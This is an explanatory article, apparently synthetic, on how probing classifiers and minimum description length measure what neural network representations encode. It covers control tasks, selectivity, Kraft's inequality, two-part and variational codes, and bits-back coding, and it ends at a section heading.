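# Prediction and compression as measures of what representations encode

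## What does it mean to say that a representation encodes a property?

A neural network turns its input, such as a sentence or an image, into long vectors of numbers and computes its output from them. Nobody decides in advance what the individual numbers stand for, so researchers try to find out which properties of the input the vectors encode. For example, they might ask whether the vector for a word encodes the word's grammatical category, or whether the vector for a photograph encodes the colour of an object in it. Since about 2015, the standard method has been to train a separate, small model to predict the property from the vector and count how often it is right. Compression offers another measure, the number of bits needed to send the values of the property to someone who already has the vectors. Interest in compression grew out of two results, published in 2018 and 2019, that raised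 problems for prediction.

The standard example is part of speech. In "they walk to work" the word *walk* is a verb, and in "a long walk" it is a noun. ELMo, a language model from 2018 that much of this literature studies, reads a whole sentence and computes a vector for each word in it, so that *walk* gets a different vector in each of the two sentences. That vector is the representation. The part of speech is the label, and in the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-annotated news text, it takes one of 45 values. The small model that predicts labels from representations is the probe. In its simplest, linear form it computes

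$$q(y \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ax + b),$$

where $x$ is the representation, $y$ a label, and $A$ and $b$ are weights fitted to annotated examples; the softmax function turns 45 raw scores into 45 probabilities that sum to one. A more flexible probe, a multilayer perceptron, puts one or more layers of hidden units between the vector and the scores. In both cases the researcher freezes the language model and trains only the probe, then measures its accuracy on words that played no part in the training.

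Hewitt's blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* states the usual inference that if a probe reaches high accuracy relative to some baseline, the property was encoded in the representation and the probe found it. *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review by Belinkov (2021), lists the terms that authors had used for what a successful probe reveals (quality, readability, extractability, usability) and notes that they often lacked a precise definition. Some authors also took a failed probe to mean that the property was absent. Researchers still infer encoding from high probe accuracy. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the internal vectors of models that answer questions about images, got near-ceiling accuracy for almost every attribute of the scene, and concluded that the vectors encode information about all of them. They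 add that a probe shows that information is available, but cannot show that the model uses it.

The weak point is the phrase "relative to some baseline". Belinkov asks how to interpret a probe's score of 87.8. It can't be interpreted without knowing what a probe would score on vectors, or on labels, where there is no property to find.

### Untrained networks and random labels

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared how much syntax networks learn from different kinds of training. They trained LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence word by word and carry a running state along, on four tasks: translation, language modelling, predicting the preceding or following sentence, and reproducing the input. For comparison, they included an untrained LSTM with random weights. On each network, they then trained a probe with one hidden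 layer of 1,000 units to predict part of speech.

When the probe was trained on all the annotated sentences, the untrained network came within about three points of the best trained network, a language model that reads in both directions. It also beat every network trained to reproduce its input. If accuracy measures encoding, this means that such training made a network worse at representing parts of speech than no training at all. The results changed when Zhang and Bowman trained the probe on fewer annotated sentences.

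| Share of the annotated sentences used to train the probe | Untrained LSTM, first layer | Best trained LSTM | Always guessing each word's most frequent tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.8 | 97.0 | 89.9 |
| 10% | 90.6 | 96.1 | 88.6 |
| 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 |

In the last column, a lookup table that ignores context reaches 89.9%, because most words nearly always have the same part of speech. A probe that can identify a word from its vector, and perhaps the words next to it, can therefore tag most words correctly without any information about grammar. Zhang and Bowman guessed that the untrained network scored so high because its random weights mix the words together but leave them recoverable, so a probe with plenty of data can memorise which configurations of words go with which tags. They tested this by training probes to identify a neighbouring word from a given vector. The probes did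 worse on every trained network than on the untrained ones, so the trained networks' good tagging must come from something other than a better record of the words.

The same puzzle arises with BERT, a much-studied language model newer than the LSTM. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the comparison on BERT, using 100 random reinitialisations. The part-of-speech probes easily beat simple guessing, but only those on the middle layers do statistically significantly better than probes on the random networks. For the sentiment of film reviews, no layer's probes do. The paper warns against concluding that the remaining layers lack part-of-speech information. Much of that information is already in the vectors that enter the network, before any context is added, and is still there after they pass through random layers. The comparison with random networks therefore isolates what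 training adds.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) kept the trained network but replaced the real task with a control task, which no network could have learned beforehand. To build one for part of speech, they gave each word type $v$ in the vocabulary (*walk* as a dictionary entry, as opposed to one occurrence of it in a text) a tag $C(v)$, drawn at random from the 45 part-of-speech tags in proportion to how common each tag really is. Every occurrence of the word then gets that tag, whatever the sentence. If *walk* is assigned the preposition tag, it is labelled a preposition everywhere. Because the tags are arbitrary but consistent, a probe has no rule to discover but can memorise the tag for each word. It can only guess the tags of words that never occurred in its training data, which limits the score it can reach.

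Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A probe with high selectivity does well on real parts of speech and badly on invented ones. Hewitt and Liang measured selectivity for a range of probes on the first layer of ELMo.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
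| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same, with 40% dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |

Scores in the real-task column barely differ, while those in the control column range over almost thirty points. The probe with 1,000 hidden units, an ordinary choice at the time, learned arbitrary tags nearly as well as real ones, and even the linear probe got 71% of the arbitrary tags right. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it made no useful difference. On a harder task, finding the word that a given word depends on grammatically, the 1,000-unit probe did slightly better on the control version than on the real one.

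### Whose structure is it?

A score of 97.3% therefore has at least two explanations. The language model may have arranged its vectors so that verbs are separated from nouns, and the probe only has to find the boundary. Or the vectors may carry other information, above all the identity of the word, from which a flexible probe with a lot of annotated data can learn to work out the part of speech. The accuracy is the same in both cases. Hewitt and Liang point out that if a representation preserves all the information in the sentence, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough data can learn any task from it. Hewitt's post compares this to photography, where an image classifier can learn to recognise objects in a camera's pictures without the camera having learned to recognise them.

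Hewitt and Liang caught what may be an instance of the probe doing the work. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co." the Treebank tags *Systems* as a singular proper noun. The 1,000-unit probe often called it a plural proper noun, and the linear probe did so much less. Their hypothesis is that the larger probe picked up one signal for "ends like a plural" and another for "proper noun" and combined them into a judgement that the language model itself had not made. They offer this as a guess from reading through the errors, and it is no more than that, but it shows concretely what it would mean for a probe to supply structure of its own. (Some theorists reject the distinction and hold that for a probe, learning the task and finding the structure are the same thing.)

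The ambiguity also complicates comparisons between layers. The linear probe scored 97.2 on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 on its second, a difference that earlier work had taken as a sign that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0 on the first. The conflict is sharper for an untrained recurrent network run on ELMo's word embeddings, the vectors ELMo assigns before using context. The 1,000-unit probe scored 97.1 on this network and 97.0 on ELMo's trained second layer, but selectivity was only 1.6 on the untrained network, compared with 8.8 on the trained layer. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that probes rely more on word identity in vectors close to the input, where it is easier to extract. Hewitt writes in a post that the numbers are consistent with this explanation but do not confirm it.

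That explanation is somewhat at odds with the claim that only the probe can learn a control task. A probe cannot memorise a tag for *walk* unless the vector lets it recognise *walk*, so control accuracy depends on the representation too. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the language model got 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task. Selectivity would have ranked it as the least selective probe in the study, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that the representation gives a probe no help when the labels are random. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) raises a narrower objection, that *love* can be a noun or a verb in a control task but never both, which makes the task unlike any natural one. Belinkov raises another, that the method suits properties of words, but it is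 less clear what to randomise when the property belongs to a whole sentence.

Researchers still use selectivity. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey of interpretability research, list control-task baselines first among their standards for probing studies. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, define decodability as selectivity when they follow twelve properties, including part of speech, through the training of two language models. Other papers adapt the idea to whatever a probe could exploit in their own setting. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes the vectors a model computes while it reasons step by step. It assigns the random labels to positions in the chain, because position alone predicts part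 of the answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) probes for labels that the word itself determines, such as the number of times a given letter occurs in it. It drops control tasks and tests the probe only on words it never saw in training, so that memorising the training words doesn't help.

### Smaller probes and less data

Both of the original papers proposed a remedy. Zhang and Bowman gave the probe less data. With 1% of the sentences, the gap between trained and untrained networks grew from 3 points to 20, and the untrained network fell below the context-free lookup table. Hewitt and Liang's main remedy was to shrink the probe. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point on real parts of speech and by twelve points on the control task. Both remedies rely on much the same reasoning, that a general rule takes few examples to learn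 and few weights to store, while a list of thousands of arbitrary word–tag pairs takes many of both.

Restricting the probe or its training data worked as a fix for part-of-speech probes, but it looked arbitrary as a way of measuring what a representation encodes. The trained network's advantage could be 3, 5.5 or 20 points depending on the amount of training data, and the method gives no reason to prefer one amount. Hewitt and Liang tried six ways of restricting a probe and found that four could deliver both high accuracy and high selectivity, but none did so over a broad range of settings, and they chose the final settings by hand. The same restriction could also help on one task and fail on another. For example, reducing the training data helped with part of speech but badly hurt accuracy on grammatical dependencies. On dependencies, even tuned probes with hidden layers could outperform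 simpler ones, so always using the simplest probe would have missed structure that seems to be there.

Voita (2020) objected in a blog post that when researchers tune a probe until it does badly on one control task, they do not know whether it is still reasonable for any other task. The tuning is also somewhat circular. Experimenters already believe that trained vectors hold more grammar than random ones and that real tags are more regular than invented ones, and they adjust the probe until its results match those beliefs. This is a sensible way to calibrate a probe, but it gives little guidance on a property about which nobody has a prior opinion.

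In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) interpreted the two remedies as indirect ways to account for the effort a probe needs to reach its score, which accuracy leaves out. They proposed measuring that effort in bits, together with the probe's errors. Without any tuning, the control labels required at least twice as many bits as the real ones.

### Measuring uncertainty in bits

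Counting in bits requires a few quantities from information theory, all calculated from probabilities. A probe already gives every possible label a probability, but accuracy uses only the most probable label.

Surprisal measures how unexpected a single outcome is. For a label $y$ to which a model gives probability $q(y)$ it is

$$-\log_2 q(y).$$

A label has a surprisal of 0 bits if the model gave it a probability of 1, 1 bit if the probability was 1/2, and 2 bits if it was 1/4. If a model gives the 45 Treebank tags equal probability, each tag has a surprisal of about 5.5 bits.

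Entropy is the average surprisal for someone who knows the true probabilities $p$:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

Suppose that *walk* is a noun three times out of four and a verb otherwise. The noun label has a surprisal of 0.42 bits and the verb label 2 bits, so the average surprisal, or entropy, is 0.81 bits. Entropy measures the uncertainty in the label, and no predictor can achieve a lower average surprisal without further information.

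Cross-entropy is the average surprisal for someone who believes $q$ when the truth is $p$:

$$H(p, q) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 q(y).$$

Probes are also normally trained to minimise cross-entropy, using the average over annotated examples in place of the unknown $p$. Suppose *walk* is a noun three times out of four, and one predictor gives "noun" a probability of 75% while another gives it 99%. Both always guess "noun", so both are 75% accurate. Their cross-entropies are 0.81 and 1.67 bits, because the overconfident predictor incurs a large loss whenever *walk* is a verb.

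The excess of cross-entropy over entropy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

which for the overconfident predictor is 0.86 bits. It is the price of holding the wrong beliefs. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ and $p$ agree.

Mutual information brings the representation in. Write $H(Y \mid X)$ for the entropy that remains in the label, on average, once the representation $X$ is known. Then

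$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

Knowing the vector for *walk* removes all 0.81 bits of uncertainty if the noun and verb vectors always differ, and none if the model gives the word the same vector in every sentence. A probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information. Its expected cross-entropy on new examples cannot fall below $H(Y \mid X)$, because the divergence is never negative, so on average the probe cannot reduce uncertainty by more than the mutual information. Belinkov therefore describes training a probe as a way of estimating mutual information.

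Defining "encodes" by mutual information alone leaves out the annotated sentences a probe needs, and the weights it must fit, before it can use the information. Mutual information depends only on the true probabilities, as if the observer knew them from the start. The vectors of Zhang and Bowman's untrained network preserve the words of the sentence well, so they may carry nearly all the information about parts of speech that the sentence contains. With 1% of the sentences, the difference between the trained and the untrained network was almost entirely in what the probe still had to learn to use that information.

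## Why can the same regularity be used both to predict labels and to compress them?

To measure how much a probe must learn before it can use a representation, researchers imagine that someone has to communicate the learned rule to someone else. Alice and Bob both have the representations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ in the same order, but only Alice has their labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$. She must send Bob every label, without error, in as few bits as possible.

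If the vectors are unrelated to the labels, Alice has to send every label. But if the verbs lie mostly on one side of a plane and the nouns on the other, she can describe the plane, let Bob use it to work out most of the labels, and send corrections for the rest. The plane shortens the message because it predicts most of the labels correctly.

The game is older than probing. Quinlan and Rivest's *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle* (1989) used it to choose between decision trees, which classify things by a series of questions. In their example, both players have a table describing the weather on fourteen Saturday mornings, but the receiver's copy lacks the last column, which records whether each morning suited an unspecified activity. Sending the column as it stands takes 14 bits. If a morning were suitable exactly when the humidity was high, the sender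 could say so in a few bits, however long the table. Hinton and van Camp's *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993) brought the game to neural networks. The sender fits a network to the data, sends its weights, and then sends the difference between the network's output and the correct output for each case. Blier and Ollivier's *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) applied the game to modern image classifiers.

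In all of these versions, the receiver has the raw inputs. Voita and Titov gave Bob a language model's representations instead, so that the length of Alice's message measures how useful those representations are for predicting the labels. That length includes only the bits Alice sends, not the representations, however long the vectors are.

### From probabilities to bits

Suppose for the moment that Alice and Bob already share a trained probe. Alice sends one unbroken string of 0s and 1s, so Bob has to be able to tell where one codeword stops and the next begins. He can if no codeword is the beginning of another. This restriction makes short codewords scarce. If Alice uses 0 as a codeword, she gives up every other string that starts with 0, which is half of all strings. The codeword 10 uses up a quarter, and in general a codeword of $\ell$ bits uses up a share of $2^{-\ell}$. The shares cannot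 add up to more than one:

$$\sum_y 2^{-\ell(y)} \le 1.$$

Under Kraft's inequality, Alice can shorten the codeword for one label only by lengthening others, just as a forecaster can raise the probability of one outcome only by lowering that of others. Because codeword lengths and probabilities obey the same constraint, any code defines a set of probabilities, $2^{-\ell(y)}$, and any set of probabilities defines a code with lengths $-\log_2 p(y)$, apart from rounding. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (2004), calls this correspondence the most important observation of the tutorial. It is also why the same regularity can be used both to predict labels and to compress them.

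The correspondence works in both directions. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) turned gzip, an ordinary file-compression program, into a predictor by assigning higher probabilities to continuations that added fewer bits to the compressed file.

For Alice and Bob, the length of the whole message is the sum of the surprisals of the labels:

$$L_p(y_{1:n} \mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i).$$

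Here $y_{1:n}$ stands for all the labels and $x_{1:n}$ for all the representations. The right-hand side is the probe's cross-entropy, or log loss, on these labels, summed instead of averaged. Training a probe in the usual way therefore already minimises the number of bits Alice would need. Most software uses natural logarithms, so the loss has to be divided by $\ln 2$, about 0.69, to give bits. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally that questions about learning become questions about compression.

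If Alice sent a separate codeword for each of 1,000 two-way labels, she would need at least 1,000 bits however good the probe was, because each codeword takes a whole number of bits, and at least one. Arithmetic coding avoids this by encoding the entire sequence as a single number between 0 and 1. Alice starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the probe's probabilities for the first label. She keeps the part that belongs to the true label, divides that part according to the probabilities for the second label, and so on. In the following example, nouns always get the lower part of the interval.

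| Word | Probe's probability for "noun" | True label | Interval that Alice keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | noun | 0 to 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.50 | verb | 0.375 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | verb | 0.469 to 0.75 |

Alice now needs a binary string that covers only numbers inside the last interval. She can use 10, which covers the numbers from 0.5 up to 0.75 when read as the start of a binary fraction. Bob runs the probe on his own copy of the vectors and makes the same divisions. He recovers the three labels from these two bits by seeing that the numbers lie below 0.75 (noun), then above 0.375 (verb), then above 0.469 (verb).

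The width of the last interval is the product of the probabilities the probe gave to the true labels, here $0.75 \times 0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.28$. Its surprisal is 1.83 bits, so rounding made Alice's message 0.17 bits longer. Rounding always adds less than two bits to a message, however many labels it contains. Computers also store the interval's ends with limited precision, but Delétang and colleagues note that this adds a negligible amount with 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic.

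Researchers who measure codelengths rarely need to run the coder. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) makes this point for audio files, where the compression rate follows directly from the model's loss. Voita and Titov likewise report theoretical codelengths without transmitting any data.

### Equal accuracy, different codelengths

Suppose we have 1,000 words, half of them nouns and half verbs. The uniform code, which treats both labels as equally likely, uses one bit per label, or 1,000 bits in total. (For $n$ words and $K$ possible labels, it uses $n \log_2 K$ bits.) We can compare four probes that each get 950 labels right.

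| Probe | Bits for the 950 right answers | Bits for the 50 wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90% confident | 144.4 | 166.1 | 310.5 |
| Always 95% confident | 70.3 | 216.1 | 286.4 |
| Always 99.9% confident | 1.4 | 498.3 | 499.7 |
| Certain about 900 words, 50–50 on the other 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The first probe gives the true label a probability of 0.9 when it is right and 0.1 when it is wrong, so the labels take $950 \times 0.152 + 50 \times 3.32$ bits to send. At 99.9% confidence, the right answers take almost no bits, but each mistake takes about ten, so the 50 mistakes together take about half as many bits as the entire uniform code. At 99.9999% confidence, each mistake takes about twenty bits, and the total is barely less than with the uniform code. If a probe gives a true label a probability of zero, Alice cannot use that probe to send the label.

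Among probes that are equally confident about every word, the one whose confidence matches its accuracy gives the shortest message. The last probe does much better because it is uncertain only about the words it might get wrong. It is undecided about 100 words, gets half of those right by chance, and labels all the rest correctly. A probe of the same kind that was undecided about 120 words would need only 120 bits, ranking second by codelength, even though its accuracy of 94% would be the lowest of these probes.

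Prediction and compression are thus equivalent when predictions are probabilities scored by log loss, but the equivalence doesn't extend to accuracy. Counting errors scores a right answer as 0 and a wrong one as 1. If those scores were lengths in bits, Alice could send 1,000 labels in 50 bits when the probe made 50 mistakes. No code can do this, because a zero-bit codeword uses all the available strings and the one-bit codeword for the other label needs another half, for a total of 1.5, while Kraft's inequality allows at most 1. Bob would know that the probe had made 50 mistakes but not which words they were on.

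Alice can fix this by sending the positions of the mistakes. Quinlan and Rivest proposed a code for this. The sender first gives the number of exceptions, $k$, and then says which of the $\binom{n}{k}$ possible sets of $k$ positions they occupy. For 50 mistakes among 1,000 labels, this takes about 10 bits for the number and 282 for the positions, or 292 in total. That is close to the 286 bits for the probe whose confidence matched its accuracy, and it applies to any two-way classifier with 95% accuracy, however poorly calibrated its confidence is. High accuracy therefore guarantees some compression, but only with a new code built on the probe's yes-or-no answers, and that code doesn't use the information in the probe's probabilities about where mistakes are likely.

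Conversely, good compression guarantees accurate prediction without further conditions. When the label a probe rates most probable is wrong, the true label has a probability of at most one half, so it takes at least one bit to encode. The number of mistakes therefore can't exceed the number of bits. A probe that compresses 1,000 labels to 100 bits predicts at least 900 of them correctly.

### The rule has to be paid for

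So far we have assumed that Bob already has the probe. In practice, Alice would train it on labels that Bob has never seen, and if we don't count the bits needed to send him the probe, she can cheat by using a lookup table of every word's true label as her probe. The table predicts all 1,000 labels with certainty, so by the formula above, sending the labels takes zero bits.

Bob, however, doesn't have the table. There are $2^{1000}$ possible tables for 1,000 two-way labels, so telling him which one is right takes 1,000 bits, the same as sending the labels directly. Kraft's inequality also rules out this shortcut. If Alice could choose her table after seeing the labels and not count the bits needed to specify it, each of the $2^{1000}$ possible messages would have a length of zero, and Bob could not tell them apart. Grünwald makes the same point about codes in general, noting that anyone who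 has seen the data can always design a code in which precisely those data have the codeword 1. Alice and Bob must therefore fix their code before either of them knows the labels. With a code fixed in advance, the chance of shortening a sequence of fair coin tosses by more than 20 bits is below one in a million.

A trained neural network raises the same difficulty as a lookup table, though less blatantly. If Alice and Bob agree only on an architecture, say one hidden layer of 1,000 units, they don't yet have a code. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains that an architecture is a family of probability distributions, one for each setting of the weights, while Kraft's inequality applies to a single distribution. Bob also needs to know which distribution Alice is using.

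The simplest is a two-part code. Alice sends the weights $\theta$ and then the labels, using the probe that those weights define:

$$L(y_{1:n} \mid x_{1:n}) = L(\theta) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

The first term is the length of the rule, and the second is what the rule leaves unexplained. Alice picks the weights that minimise the sum. This is the earliest form of the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978 in *Modeling by the Shortest Data Description*. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) summarises the principle as the view that the shortest description of a set of data provides the best explanation of it. The idea grew out of work in the 1960s by Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin, who independently studied the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given sequence. No algorithm can find that program for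 every sequence, so Rissanen and later researchers used more restricted descriptions whose lengths they could compute.

To see the trade-off, take the same 1,000 nouns and verbs and suppose Alice can send each weight of a probe in 8 bits.

| What Alice sends | Rule | Labels, given the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labels alone, with the uniform code | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A probe with 20 weights, 95% accurate and 95% confident | 160 | 286 | 446 |
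| A probe with 100 weights, always right and certain | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| A lookup table | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The small probe gives the shorter message despite its 50 mistakes, because the larger probe's 80 additional weights take 640 bits to send and save only the 286 bits needed to correct those mistakes. With 10,000 labels, the larger probe would give the shorter message. Alice sends the weights only once, so if both probes had the same error rates as before, the small one would need about 3,000 bits in total and the large one still 800. The lookup table would grow to 10,000 bits, because it has to contain an entry for every label.

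A real network's parameters can take up far more space than the data they help compress. Delétang and colleagues used Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, to compress the first billion bytes of the English Wikipedia. It reduced them to 8.9% of their original size, compared with 32.3% for gzip. With the model's parameters included, at two bytes each, the total was fourteen times the size of the uncompressed text. Blier and Ollivier calculated that the labels of MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits, take 199,000 bits to send under the uniform code. The weights of a network that classifies such digits with 98.4% accuracy take up more than 8.6 million bits if each is sent as a 32-bit number. By that count, sending the labels using the network would take far more bits than the uniform code, even though the network clearly captures a strong regularity.

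Sending each weight at 32 bits uses more bits than necessary, since the network would work about as well with most of its weights rounded off. The main alternatives that use fewer bits are the variational code, which sends weights only as precisely as necessary, and the online code, which never sends them. The length of a rule also depends on the code that Alice and Bob have agreed on, a choice that Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) call potentially arbitrary in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*.

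Counting the bits needed to encode a network's weights reveals memorisation in practice. Blier and Ollivier trained a network on MNIST twice, once with the true labels and once with random ones. Ordinary training can fit the random labels, so accuracy on the training images would suggest that the network had learned something. The researchers then used a training method that includes the bits for the weights in the loss. With random labels, the description length settled at that of the uniform code, and the weights held no information. With true labels, it fell well below that, and the weights accounted for about half of the remaining bits.

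### How much a representation can save

The mutual information between representations and labels limits how many bits Alice can save, whatever code she uses. Suppose that the pairs of representations and labels are independent draws from one true distribution. By Kraft's inequality, any code that Alice and Bob agree on corresponds to some probabilities for the labels, so its average length per label, like a probe's expected cross-entropy, cannot fall below $H(Y \mid X)$. If Bob had no representations, the best possible code would use an average of $H(Y)$ bits per label. The expected saving per label is therefore at most $H(Y) - H(Y \mid X) = I(X;Y)$.

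The same argument applies to two-part codes. A message that contains a rule followed by corrections is still a code for the whole sequence of labels, so its expected length is at least $n H(Y \mid X)$. Sending the rule can only use up part of the saving that mutual information allows.

If nouns and verbs are equally common, $H(Y)$ is one bit. If the probe that needed 310 bits did as well on average on new words, it would save 0.69 bits per label, so the mutual information would be at least that large. The overconfident probe would give a lower bound of only 0.5 bits because its probabilities are less accurate, even though the vectors contain the same information.

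The ceiling applies to savings over $H(Y)$, which equals the uniform code's length per label only if all labels are equally common. Blier and Ollivier also state it for the uniform code, which is wrong for uneven labels. If 950 of the 1,000 words were nouns, Alice could send the labels in about 286 bits without looking at the vectors, by using a code that uses fewer bits for "noun". She would save 714 bits compared with the uniform code, and none of that saving would be due to the representation. Parts of speech are far from equally common, so a comparison with the uniform code always includes some saving of this kind. This saving cancels out when researchers compare two representations on the same labels.

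High mutual information is necessary for a short description, but not sufficient. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, each different word gets a random label. If coin tosses label 1,000 different words and the vectors identify the words perfectly, an observer who already knows the list of labels can determine each label from the vector, so the mutual information is one bit per label, the maximum. But Alice has to send the list, which takes 1,000 bits, so she saves nothing. If the 1,000 words were instead 100 different ones occurring ten times each, the list would take 100 bits and she would save 900. Control labels therefore compress when words recur, but their rule gets longer with every new word in the vocabulary.

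Probing with description length therefore replaces the question of whether a probe can recover the label with a different one: how many bits does the representation save on these labels once the rule is counted? In symbols, the saving is

$$L(y_{1:n}) - \min_\theta\big[L(\theta) + L_{p_\theta}(y_{1:n} \mid x_{1:n})\big],$$

where $L(y_{1:n})$ is the cost of the labels to someone without the representations. The answer is a quantity, so it can separate the two explanations of a high accuracy. If the vectors already keep verbs apart from nouns, a short rule is enough and most of the saving remains. If the probe has to work out the parts of speech from the identity of the words, Alice must send everything it worked out.

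## How is the description length of labels computed?

A fixed probe's log loss determines how many bits it takes to send the labels, but the number of bits needed to send the probe itself is harder to determine. Voita and Titov trained a probe with about two million weights on the 950,028 labelled words in the training part of the Penn Treebank. At 32 bits per weight, sending that probe would take 66 million bits, while the uniform code sends all the labels in 5.2 million. Voita and Titov avoided this problem with the variational code, in which Alice sends imprecise weights, and the online code, in which Bob trains the probe himself.

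### Sending imprecise weights

Before either knows the labels, Alice and Bob agree on a prior $\alpha$, a probability distribution over weights, such as a bell curve centred on zero. Suppose Alice rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a small number $\epsilon$. The prior gives a rounded weight $\theta$ a probability of about $\alpha(\theta)\epsilon$, so sending it takes $-\log_2 \alpha(\theta) - \log_2 \epsilon$ bits. Rounding ten times more finely adds 3.3 bits per weight. Hinton and van Camp objected to rounding every weight equally finely, because the exact values of some weights barely affect a network's predictions.

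In the variational code, training therefore gives each weight a range of values instead of a single one. The result is a distribution $\beta$ over the weights, usually with a separate mean and spread for each. A wide spread means that many values would work about equally well. The codelength is

$$L_\beta(y_{1:n} \mid x_{1:n}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\Big[-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)\Big].$$

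The first term, the divergence of $\beta$ from the prior, is the number of bits needed to send the probe's weights. The second is the expected log loss of a probe whose weights are drawn at random from $\beta$. Training adjusts the means and spreads to minimise the sum. Widening a weight's spread reduces the bits needed to send it, as long as the spread stays narrower than the prior's, but it also makes the predictions noisier, so the labels take more bits. A weight therefore ends up precise only if the precision saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the weights. The code takes its name from variational inference, whose usual objective, the evidence lower bound, is this sum with its sign reversed.

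### Getting bits back

Hinton and van Camp used the bits-back argument, described next, to explain why the divergence is a number of bits. This needs explaining because an imprecise weight seems to take more bits to send than a precise one, since Alice appears to need to send both a mean and a spread. *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) traces the idea to a 1990 paper by Wallace.

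1. Alice trains on all the labels and obtains $\beta$.
2. She draws one precise value for each weight from $\beta$. The draw requires random bits, and she takes them from some other compressed file that Bob also wants, such as a photograph.
3. She sends the precise weights, very finely rounded, using a code based on the prior.
4. She sends the labels using the probe with those weights.
5. Bob decodes the weights and then the labels. He now has everything that Alice trained on, so he runs the same training and obtains the same $\beta$.
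6. From $\beta$ and the weights that Alice drew, Bob works out which random bits she used, and so recovers part of the photograph.

Alice has also sent part of another file, so the bits for that file don't count towards the description length of the labels. Sending a weight $\theta$ takes $-\log_2 \alpha(\theta) - \log_2 \epsilon$ bits, and Bob recovers $-\log_2 \beta(\theta) - \log_2 \epsilon$ bits of the other file. The rounding terms cancel, and the difference, averaged over draws from $\beta$, is the divergence. The table shows this calculation for a single weight, with a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and rounding to the nearest 0.001.

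| Distribution of the weight after training | Bits sent | Bits returned | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.1 | 11.48 | 8.69 | 2.79 |
| Mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.5 | 11.65 | 11.01 | 0.64 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 (the prior itself) | 12.01 | 12.01 | 0 |

Rounding to 0.0001 would add 3.32 bits to each of the two middle columns and leave the last column unchanged. If training gives no information about a weight, that weight takes no bits, however many digits Alice sends.

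If $\beta$ could take any shape, the best choice would be the posterior, the distribution over weights that follows from the prior and the labels by Bayes' rule. The codelength would then be

$$-\log_2 \int p_\theta(y_{1:n} \mid x_{1:n})\,\alpha(\theta)\,d\theta,$$

where the integral is the evidence, the probability that the model gives to all the labels when averaged over the prior. Honkela and Valpola show that any other $\beta$ makes the code longer by exactly the divergence of $\beta$ from the posterior. For a neural network nobody can compute the posterior, so nobody knows how large this excess is. Shaw and colleagues accordingly describe the variational code as an approximation to an ideal Bayesian code, and one that still needs a seemingly arbitrary prior. Hinton and van Camp avoided part of that choice by adjusting the mean and variance of the prior during training. They ignored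 the bits needed to send those two numbers.

### Priors that prune the probe

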